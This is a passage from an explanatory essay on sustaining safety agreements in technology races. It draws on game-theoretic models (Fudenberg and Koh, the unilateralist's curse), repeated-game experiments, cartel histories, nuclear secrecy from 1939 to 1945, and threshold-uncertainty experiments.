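| Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Highest tolerable chance of ending per period, at a discount factor of 0.95 | 47% | 5% |
| Most periods a breach can stay hidden, at a discount factor of 0.9 | 6 | 1 |

### Two firms that can slow down and speed up

These calculations treat restraint as a yes-or-no choice and the danger as constant. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh described earlier, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment. The chance of disaster depends on how far the leader's capability exceeds a safety threshold, and it never falls as that gap widens. The threshold can represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. A firm's capability is the sum of its past development, so a pause stops it from growing but does not reduce it. A leader that pauses above the threshold therefore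 remains in danger until the threshold, which keeps advancing during the pause, catches up.

The model centers on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind develops at full speed to catch up, while the leader goes as far past the safety threshold as suits it and then pauses until either its rival or the threshold catches up. Pacing firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along with it. If they are already slightly above the threshold, both pause, but if they are far above it, both race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and leave them exposed in the meantime. An agreement to pace can therefore come too late, even for firms that would have kept it earlier.

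The level of risk determines which strategy can last. When risk is low, a firm that races alone earns at least as much as if both raced, and it faces the same danger, because only the leader's technology counts toward the danger. It can therefore secure the racing payoff whatever its rival does. If that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing together, no threat can restrain it. When risk is moderate, both firms prefer pacing together, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. The threat to race after a breach is therefore credible, and a grim trigger can sustain pacing. When risk is high, a leader gains by slowing down even without a threat.

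The middle range has no threshold like 0.5 or 0.9 because each firm sees its rival's speed immediately, so a breach brings no head start. Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing is possible there whenever, at every point along the way, each firm does at least as well by pacing as by racing. Pacing can last under a wider range of conditions when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater or the firms are more patient. But if the risk rises in proportion to the gap, the firms may still race even when safety progresses almost as fast as their top speed. For some values in the middle range, the firms could earn more by taking turns running ahead of safety than by pacing, so their most profitable agreement is not the safest one.

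Racing can again give a firm a head start if its progress is hidden. In a second version of the model, a new system becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay between development and release. A firm that secretly races during the delay keeps its lead permanently, because its rival can then go no faster than the firm does. When the risk is in the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is below some limit. When the risk is low, pacing fails however short the delay, and when the risk is high, it can survive any delay.

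The limits vary sharply with the risk. In the worked example described earlier, the cutoffs between the three ranges of risk were 0.5 and 1. With the same rates, and a risk that is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing at a risk of 0.9 can survive a delay in learning about a rival's work as long as the time two racing firms would need to raise their profits by 84 percent. At a risk of 0.6, the delay can last only as long as they would need to raise them by 9 percent. It also becomes too late to pause sooner when the risk is lower. At a risk of 0.9, level firms will wait for safety to catch up if that takes no longer than racing firms need for 13 percent growth, but at 0.6 the limit is the time needed for 4 percent. Firms near the lower cutoff therefore need almost immediate knowledge of each other's internal work, which outside evaluators could supply.

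The model leaves out several features of a real race. It has only two firms, neither of which can speed up safety research, and development costs them nothing. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about harm to society as well as profit. Most important here, the model has no finish line. Profits grow smoothly with capability, and a firm that falls behind can always keep competing. Only a disaster ends the game, and since racing makes a disaster more likely, firms have a reason to hold back. If a rival could win for good, they would have a reason to race. The results therefore fit a long competition between established firms better than the last months before a decisive breakthrough.

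### What people do in repeated games

Laboratory experiments can test the threshold directly because the experimenter sets every payoff. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. Pairs of players faced a prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with a fixed probability known to everyone, which served as the discount factor. When a game ended, players started another under the same rules, usually with a new partner.

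| Share of players cooperating in the first round | Threshold not met | Threshold met |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh game | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth game | 17% | 53% |

People cooperated more when the threshold was met, and the gap widened with experience, mainly because they stopped cooperating when it was not met. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had also found that cooperation in games below the threshold falls to low levels as players gain experience. Members of a new agreement may therefore keep it at first out of goodwill, even though the payoffs will not support cooperation for long.

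Even where the threshold was met, about half the players refused to cooperate. One reason is that the threshold leaves out S, the payoff to a party that keeps the agreement while the other breaks it, which matters to a player who is unsure what the other will do. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to use a grim trigger or to break the agreement every time, cooperating is the better choice only when the discount factor is at least (T − R + P − S)/(T − S). With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this stricter threshold is 0.6. If S were −10 instead of 0, the ordinary threshold would still be 0.5, but the stricter one would rise to 0.87.

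By the fifteenth game, 63 percent of players cooperated where the stricter threshold was met, compared with 20 percent where it was not. Meeting the threshold did not guarantee cooperation, which became common only when the discount factor was well above it. A company that fears permanent defeat if it alone holds back is like a player with a very low S, the payoff for cooperating while the other player defects. It may break an agreement that both sides would have gained by keeping.

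Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games that had a known last round. People cooperated significantly more when the end was random, as theory predicts. Reasoning back from the last round describes actual behavior less well, because many players in games with a known end cooperate at first and stop as the end approaches. Dal Bó and Fréchette report an experiment with contributions to a shared fund in which a random ending did not raise contributions overall, although contributions fell more steeply from first round to last when players knew the end. If rivals in a technology race behave similarly, their agreement could hold for years and then fail late, when the danger may be greatest.

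### What ends cartels

Cartels provide evidence from outside the laboratory, with real money and experienced managers. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argued that price-fixing firms are often most tempted to cheat when demand is high. A firm that undercuts its rivals in a boom wins unusually large sales, but the punishment comes later, when demand is closer to normal. This is the case described above, in which all payoffs double for one period. At a discount factor of 0.6, the breach then gains 4, while the punishment takes away only 3 in present value.

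In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, the cartel can survive the boom by lowering its price until cheating no longer pays. Rivals with a safety agreement could similarly ask less of one another as the prize grows, until none would gain more than 3 by breaching it. They may therefore have to weaken their safety promises to keep any agreement at all, but the weaker agreement may not prevent the disaster.

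Rotemberg and Saloner supported their theory with evidence from railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices, but later tests have had mixed results. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, although prices in high-margin industries tended to move against the business cycle, as the theory predicts. The survey by Levenstein and Suslow includes one study in which highway contractors' bids fell as employment rose, and another in which American export cartels were more likely to end in downturns that firms could foresee. Part of the disagreement may come from how long booms last. If high demand today makes high demand tomorrow more likely, a boom also raises the profits firms expect from future cooperation, and theory then predicts that cooperation is harder to sustain in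 recessions instead.

Many cartels last for years. Across nine samples in Levenstein and Suslow's survey, the average life ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Among 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted a single year, and about twice as many lasted four to six years. Some have survived for decades. The more recent *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* covers 120 cartels that Brazilian authorities punished between 1999 and 2022. These cartels lasted four years on average, but about a fifth collapsed within three months. Most of these figures leave out undiscovered cartels, and attempts that failed quickly leave few records, so the figures are a poor guide to a new agreement's chances of survival.

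Secret cheating, the central danger in the theory, ended few of the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow examined. Across 50 periods of collusion in 19 industries, new competitors ended just over a third, disputes over terms about a quarter, war about 15 percent, legal action a little over 10 percent, and cheating less than 10 percent. In four other samples, all of international cartels, cheating and disagreement together ended between 24 and 59 percent, but those figures do not separate the two.

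Cheating may be rare because successful cartels work hard to detect it. Some sell their whole output through a joint agency, which leaves members little opportunity to undercut each other. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, members shared sales figures every month, and a company that exceeded its quota had to buy acid the next year from one that had fallen short. American sugar refiners heard accusations of cheating at their trade association, and when they found a real violation, they usually ignored or matched it instead of starting a price war.

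Actual punishment, by contrast, is a sign that an agreement is unstable. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fail. This is consistent with the theory that the threat of punishment sustains restraint, because an effective threat does not have to be carried out. They also found that changes in firms' own discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not, so an agreement may last only as long as its most impatient member finds it worth keeping.

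Dow Chemical, an American bromine producer, had agreed to leave certain markets to German producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow for breaking the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow report that Dow began selling in those markets as soon as this became clear.

### Cartels share a profit, safety agreements share a cost

Safety agreements are harder to sustain than cartels. Members of a successful cartel earn more money every year that they cooperate, so they can see how much they would lose by breaking the agreement. Members of a safety agreement give up money or speed in return for a lower chance of disaster. They cannot observe the disasters they prevent, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the agreement. A firm that underestimates the danger will overestimate P, its payoff when everyone breaks the agreement. If the firm puts P at 2.5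 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it puts P above 3, it sees no gain from the agreement, however patient it is.

The higher profits also help a cartel cover costs such as monitoring and compensation for members who lose sales. A safety agreement produces no such income, so its members have to pay for inspections on top of what they give up by holding back. Both kinds of agreement attract outsiders. A cartel's high prices draw in new competitors, and rivals who hold back from a discovery leave it for someone else to make.

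Punishing a breach is also more dangerous in a safety agreement than in a cartel. When a cartel punishes a breach with a price war, its members lose money but their customers benefit. If one developer breaks a safety agreement and the others respond by dropping their own precautions, they increase the danger to themselves and everyone else. They may therefore prefer to keep their precautions, and a developer that expects this has less reason to fear punishment for breaking the agreement.

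Finally, the members of a collapsed cartel can form another. Potash producers formed eight cartels, which lasted between one and 20 years. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a working cartel in 1894. They used what they had learned to build a stronger one in 1906, which lasted 50 years. Rivals who break an agreement on routine safety practices can also make a new one. But if they agree to hold back from a discovery and one of them makes it anyway, they cannot return to the position they had agreed to preserve.

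## Not knowing what rivals are doing: nuclear physicists, 1939 to 1945

Repeated dealings sustain restraint only if each party can find out what the others have done. Rivals in a technology race may not know how close the others are to the discovery, or whether they are keeping the agreement. Each party acts on what it believes about these two things, so a false belief can break an agreement or drive a race just as a true one can. Both happened among nuclear physicists between 1939 and 1945.

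### Szilard's appeal

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If each fission released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic.

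Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered, "Nuts!" Szilard also suspected that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was studying fission, because he had learned of a telegram that described Joliot's experiments as secret. Weart doubts that the telegram concerned fission, but the group was indeed studying it. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might agree to withhold results on neutrons, and that he would send a cable if they did.

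Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski waited some weeks, received no cable and assumed that Szilard had given up. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. They believed that laboratories everywhere were trying to get the same result, but only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

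The Columbia physicists had found the neutrons too, and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. When he saw the French report, he argued that no secret was left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also expected Joliot to stop publishing if Columbia withheld its papers, because otherwise the Americans would know Joliot's results but he would not know theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia.

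While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Halban on 31 March. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back results. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers.

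The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because the American press had reported the Carnegie group's work in February. Szilard answered that the group had seen only delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect, and had since agreed to cooperate. Joliot decided to publish anyway. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which the journal printed on 22 April. Pegram concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its papers.

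The French estimate was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the German army took over uranium research on 1 September after several such letters. Weart blames the French publication for setting off official programs in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. But withholding it might only have delayed these programs, because German chemists had already discovered fission and the first French report was already in print.

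### Why the French would not wait

Joliot's team feared that they would lose credit for their discoveries, and with it the money they needed to develop nuclear power. Weisskopf's plan would have protected their credit, since a dated manuscript would show who had made a discovery first. But it could not protect them if another laboratory stayed outside the plan and published, and how much they feared this depended on whether they expected others to comply.

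The French physicists found it hard to believe that everyone would withhold their results. Nobody had tried such a pact before, and as far as they knew, only two Central European refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department were promoting it. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have been more convincing. An American news agency, Science Service, had also wrongly reported on 16 March that the French result merely confirmed the Carnegie group's, which gave the impression that Americans were already publishing the important facts.

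The French were too pessimistic about their rivals' conduct. Columbia, the only group close to their result, was holding its papers back, and the Carnegie group and prominent British physicists had agreed to cooperate. But the pact was less solid than Weisskopf's cable suggested. Pegram had not decided whether Columbia would keep silent, and Bohr had apparently not yet mailed his letter. Weart's judgment that the plan came "within an inch of success" therefore seems generous. The French refusal then led Columbia to publish as well, which was what the French had feared.

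The scientists' belief in open science was sincere but probably not decisive. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy, but Fermi had similar principles and still agreed to wait. When war broke out in September, scientists in France, like those in Britain and Germany, stopped publishing on fission.

The French also doubted that papers circulating privately in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands, and they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Knowing more about Columbia's conduct would not have removed either objection, so it might not have saved the pact.

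### Why secrecy held from 1940

American physicists continued to publish on fission after the war began in Europe. Szilard hoped that a new government committee on uranium would impose secrecy, but at its meeting in April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own calculations on how a reactor might work, and he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his thesis. He also proposed paying young physicists who held back their work, since they had not yet made their names.

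Fermi and Anderson had meanwhile measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. This meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram now favored secrecy and asked him to comply.

In late May, Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would undergo fission. Turner did not realize he had described the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June, the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner had predicted but had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain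 protested the letter's publication.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a systematic way to keep sensitive fission research out of print. He chaired a new subcommittee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and on his own initiative wrote to journal editors proposing that they send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement.

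The war made this possible. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit's task was also easier than Szilard's. Britain and France had already stopped publishing, so he needed only American cooperation, and nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*. Physicists who held back a result no longer had to trust every other laboratory to do the same, because the journals would hold back competitors' papers too. The promise to protect credit probably helped, but Weisskopf had made a similar offer in 1939.

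The arrangement covered even the most valuable results. Glenn Seaborg's team at the University of California sent the *Physical Review* two letters after discovering plutonium in December 1940. According to a book review in *Inference* (2021), the details were not published until after the war.

### What the silence concealed and revealed

The graphite measurement may have been the most important result the physicists withheld. German scientists wrongly concluded from experiments later in 1940 that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, the rare form of hydrogen in heavy water, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi and Anderson's figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. British and Soviet scientists also overlooked carbon at first, so the secrecy held back an ally as well.

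Even with a graphite reactor, Germany would still have been far from a bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), emphasizes Germany's decision in 1942 not to give the work priority. The Germans thought that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could manage, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The missing measurement probably slowed their reactor research, and a working reactor might have changed their estimate of the effort, but they would still have needed the industrial program that they chose not to build.

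The lack of publications also led Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist, to conclude that the Americans had a secret project. He noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear physics. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, he found that no fission papers had come from England, the United States or Germany for two years. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

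Stalin approved a bomb program later that year, but Flerov's letter may not have been the reason. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books in 1995, noted that Soviet intelligence had also obtained information about German work and a British report that a bomb was feasible. The program remained slow until after Hiroshima, when Stalin ordered a crash effort.

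Flerov correctly inferred a secret project from the absence of fission papers. But the papers would also have stopped appearing if physicists had agreed to end the research, so outsiders could not have told a halt from a secret project by reading the journals.

### A race against a rival far behind

American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943." He had no intelligence from Germany and, as Wellerstein explains, assumed that German physicists understood as much as his own. They did, but they had judged a bomb much harder and riskier to build than the Americans had, and they felt free to go slowly because they thought nobody could succeed. The Americans sped up, fearing that Germany might be ahead.

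Evidence that Germany was far behind arrived gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of industrial-scale work. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists already knew this in the summer of 1943, but the Americans did not accept what they heard. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he would not treat the question as settled until someone had accounted for Germany's early interest and reported stocks of raw material.

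Groves's own intelligence operation, the Alsos mission, followed the Allied armies into Europe. It captured most of Germany's key nuclear scientists, stores of uranium ore and thousands of research documents, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers at Strasbourg, as HistoryNet describes, and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves apparently remained unconvinced until the following spring. It is hard to prove that a secret program does not exist, but Wellerstein also points out that the doubt was convenient, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything.

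By then, the project no longer depended on the German threat. In June 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson was already using the past tense when he described the race with Germany to members of Congress. The planned target had gradually shifted to Japan, which had no atomic bomb to deter. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the British team at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, and left in December 1944. He had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and he wrote in 1985 that his purpose there ended once it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. An obituary in The New York Review of Books (2005), based partly on his e-mails, reports that he decided to leave because of news of the Alsos findings. As far as its author knew, no other scientist did the same.

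In the extract published as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat gave several reasons why others stayed. The one he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers if they said so. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

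His account calls for some caution because he wrote it 40 years later and, once he decided to leave, security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons with colleagues. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version, though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports that papers he left behind contradict parts of his account. But none of the explanations he gave for his colleagues' decisions depends on a German bomb. The work continued even after the belief about Germany that had started it was corrected.

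### When it helps to know a rival's position

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied how knowing a rival's position affects danger. They added luck to the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described earlier. A state's performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer no longer always wins. State A beats state B with probability

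1/(1 + e^(−m(k_A − k_B))).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If A's performance is 0.1 higher than B's, A wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20.

They then compared races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. As in the earlier model, public knowledge leads rivals with similar capabilities to cut safety and lets rivals with very different capabilities take more care, but which effect is larger now depends on m. In their main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

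Given the payoffs, two states that know they are level each choose a safety level of 2/(0.9m), up to the maximum of 1. They take no risk when m is 2, but the chance of disaster is 63 percent when m is 6 and 89 percent when m is 20. If they know that one leads by 0.8, the chance of disaster when m is 6 is about 25 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Learning about a rival's progress can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 revealed that the race was close, and the United States sped up its own program and launched a satellite four months later. These cases do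 not test the theory, since many other things drove both races.

The model also suggests why knowledge of Germany's position might have mattered more in 1942 than in 1939. Early estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a small lead meant little. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and a lead of a few months looked decisive. If they had learned then that Germany was far behind, they would have had less reason to hurry. Albert Einstein, whose appeal to the American government had helped start the work, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. But if Germany had been level with them, as Compton feared, knowing this for certain would have pushed them to go even faster. The model has only two states and a fixed prize, so it cannot represent what happened after 1944,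 when the United States found other reasons to want the bomb.

### Why it helps to know a rival's conduct

The states in this model have no agreement with each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues note in their preprint that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because each state can make its behavior depend on the other's. They cite Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), which describes a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side has to be able to see whether the other is complying.

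In the assurance game described at the start, evidence that the rival is complying makes a party more confident without changing the payoffs, but news about the rival's position can change them. Suppose a party learns that its rival is level with it and that a short burst of work would win the race. The payoff for being the only one to break the agreement might then rise from 2 to 5, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone is not enough to sustain the agreement.

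The ideal inspection would therefore show whether a rival is keeping its promise without showing how far its work has advanced, but this is hard to arrange. Weisskopf's plan would have revealed both, because the laboratories would have sent each other their unpublished results. An editor holding sealed, dated manuscripts could have confirmed to Joliot that Columbia was not publishing, which was all the pact required, without telling him what Columbia had found. A pact to stop the research would have needed inspectors inside the laboratories, who could hardly have avoided seeing how far the work had gone. They would also have needed to visit often, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a long enough delay in detecting hidden work can make restraint impossible.

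## Disagreement about the danger, and why one dissenter is enough

Joliot refused in 1939 partly because he thought a bomb was many years away, while Szilard feared one much sooner. Such disagreements can break a commitment even when everyone means well, because the person who thinks the danger is smallest is the most likely to act. If one person can release a result or a technology alone, everyone else's restraint does not prevent it.

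### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name and a simple model. Several people can each take an action that would affect everyone, and each will take it only if it seems to do more good than harm. Nobody knows its true value. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low and doesn't depend on anyone else's error. If the action is in fact harmful, each person has some probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of n people goes ahead is

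1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 23 percent for five people and 64 percent for twenty. It passes 50 percent at fourteen people. To keep the risk for a group of twenty at 5 percent, each person's chance of error would have to be about 0.25 percent.

The average estimate in this model is accurate, but the highest estimate determines whether the act goes ahead, and it tends to be further above the true value in a larger group. The winner of an auction often overpays for the same reason. Moderately harmful acts are the hardest to prevent. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the act's true value is −1, there is about an even chance that at least one of four people will go ahead. If the true value is −2, the chance is about 9 percent.

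The result also depends on the errors being independent. Twenty people who rely on the same evidence will tend to make the same mistake or none, so the chance that at least one of them acts stays closer to 5 percent. Rivals who hide their findings from one another are more likely to make independent errors.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War.

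People also act alone too often in experiments. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. The participants shared a goal but had different information, and any of them could impose an outcome on everyone. They often did so when that outcome looked only slightly better than the alternative based on their own information, even though others might know more. Fear of sole responsibility for a bad result made people more reluctant to act, which reduced the excess when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A technology that only a handful of laboratories can build may therefore be safer in this respect than one that hundreds can build.

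### Remedies, and the good acts they would block

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is to share evidence and arguments before anyone acts. But the parties may not know who else could act, the evidence itself may be dangerous to share, and people often still disagree after seeing all of it.

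A person can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. The decision to act alone matters only if everyone else has decided against it, so an optimist should ask what the act is probably worth given that all the others think it harmful. In one worked example, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, an estimate above 1, which is one standard deviation of the error in the estimates. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. But few people reason this precisely, and the calculation usually requires guessing how many others could act.

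The remaining approach is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide, by following existing laws or customs, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. Majority voting is very effective in the model. If each of five people has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging an act safe, the act will go ahead about 0.1 percent of the time under majority vote, compared with 23 percent when any one of them may act alone. But it is hard to say who should vote. People who always thought the act a bad idea may never have learned how to do it, so a vote among those who can will favor the optimists. National laws can also recreate the problem among countries, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

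Deferring to the group can also block good acts. Suppose an act is beneficial, but each of five people has only a 40 percent chance of recognizing this. The act will happen 92 percent of the time if any of them may act alone, and 32 percent under majority voting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among his peers and followed the result.

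Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history, since many advances began with people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They add that the curse may have been a useful counterweight in earlier societies, which strongly suppressed dissent, but that modern science needs it less because it rewards being original and first. The objection is also weaker when an act is irreversible. Nobody can withdraw a weapon design once it is published, whereas a group that wrongly holds back can usually reconsider, though people may suffer from the delay.

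### Pledges to avoid a disaster that begins at an unknown point

Uncertainty can undermine a commitment even among people who agree about the odds. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

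Each student first proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding. After seeing everyone's pledges, each student made a single actual contribution. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be any value within a given range.

The width of the range determines which game the players are in. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is w chips wide, each extra chip within it lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w, which is worth 15/w euros to the buyer. A player whose partners are all doing their share therefore gains by doing the same only if w is less than about 15.8 (15/0.95). The group is in an assurance game if the range is narrower than this and in a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider.

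| Threshold, in chips | Average pledge | Average contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Results for ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 8 averted disaster |
| 145 to 155 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 4 certain to avert it, 6 with a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | None averted it |
| 135 to 165 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | None averted it |
| 100 to 200 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | 9 with no chance, 1 with a 7% chance |

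As the range of possible thresholds widened, average pledges rose slightly while contributions fell by half. In a questionnaire afterward, players with a known threshold or a narrow range said they had pledged mainly to signal what they intended to give, while those with a wider range said they had pledged mainly to encourage others to give. Ambitious pledges were therefore poor evidence of what players would do in the wide-range games, where the others most needed that evidence.

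Each player in this experiment decided only once, but rivals can often see what the others do and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. Players started with $40 each, saw all contributions after every round, and lost 90 percent of their remaining money if their group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Nine out of ten groups reached the threshold when it was known to be $120. When the threshold could be anywhere between $0 and $240, only three out of ten groups contributed at least $120.

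Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–$156 made little difference, and four of ten groups reached $120. Narrowing it to $108–$132 significantly increased contributions in the second half. Seven of ten groups then reached $120, although with so few groups the improvement from three to seven could be chance. Only two of those ten groups gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

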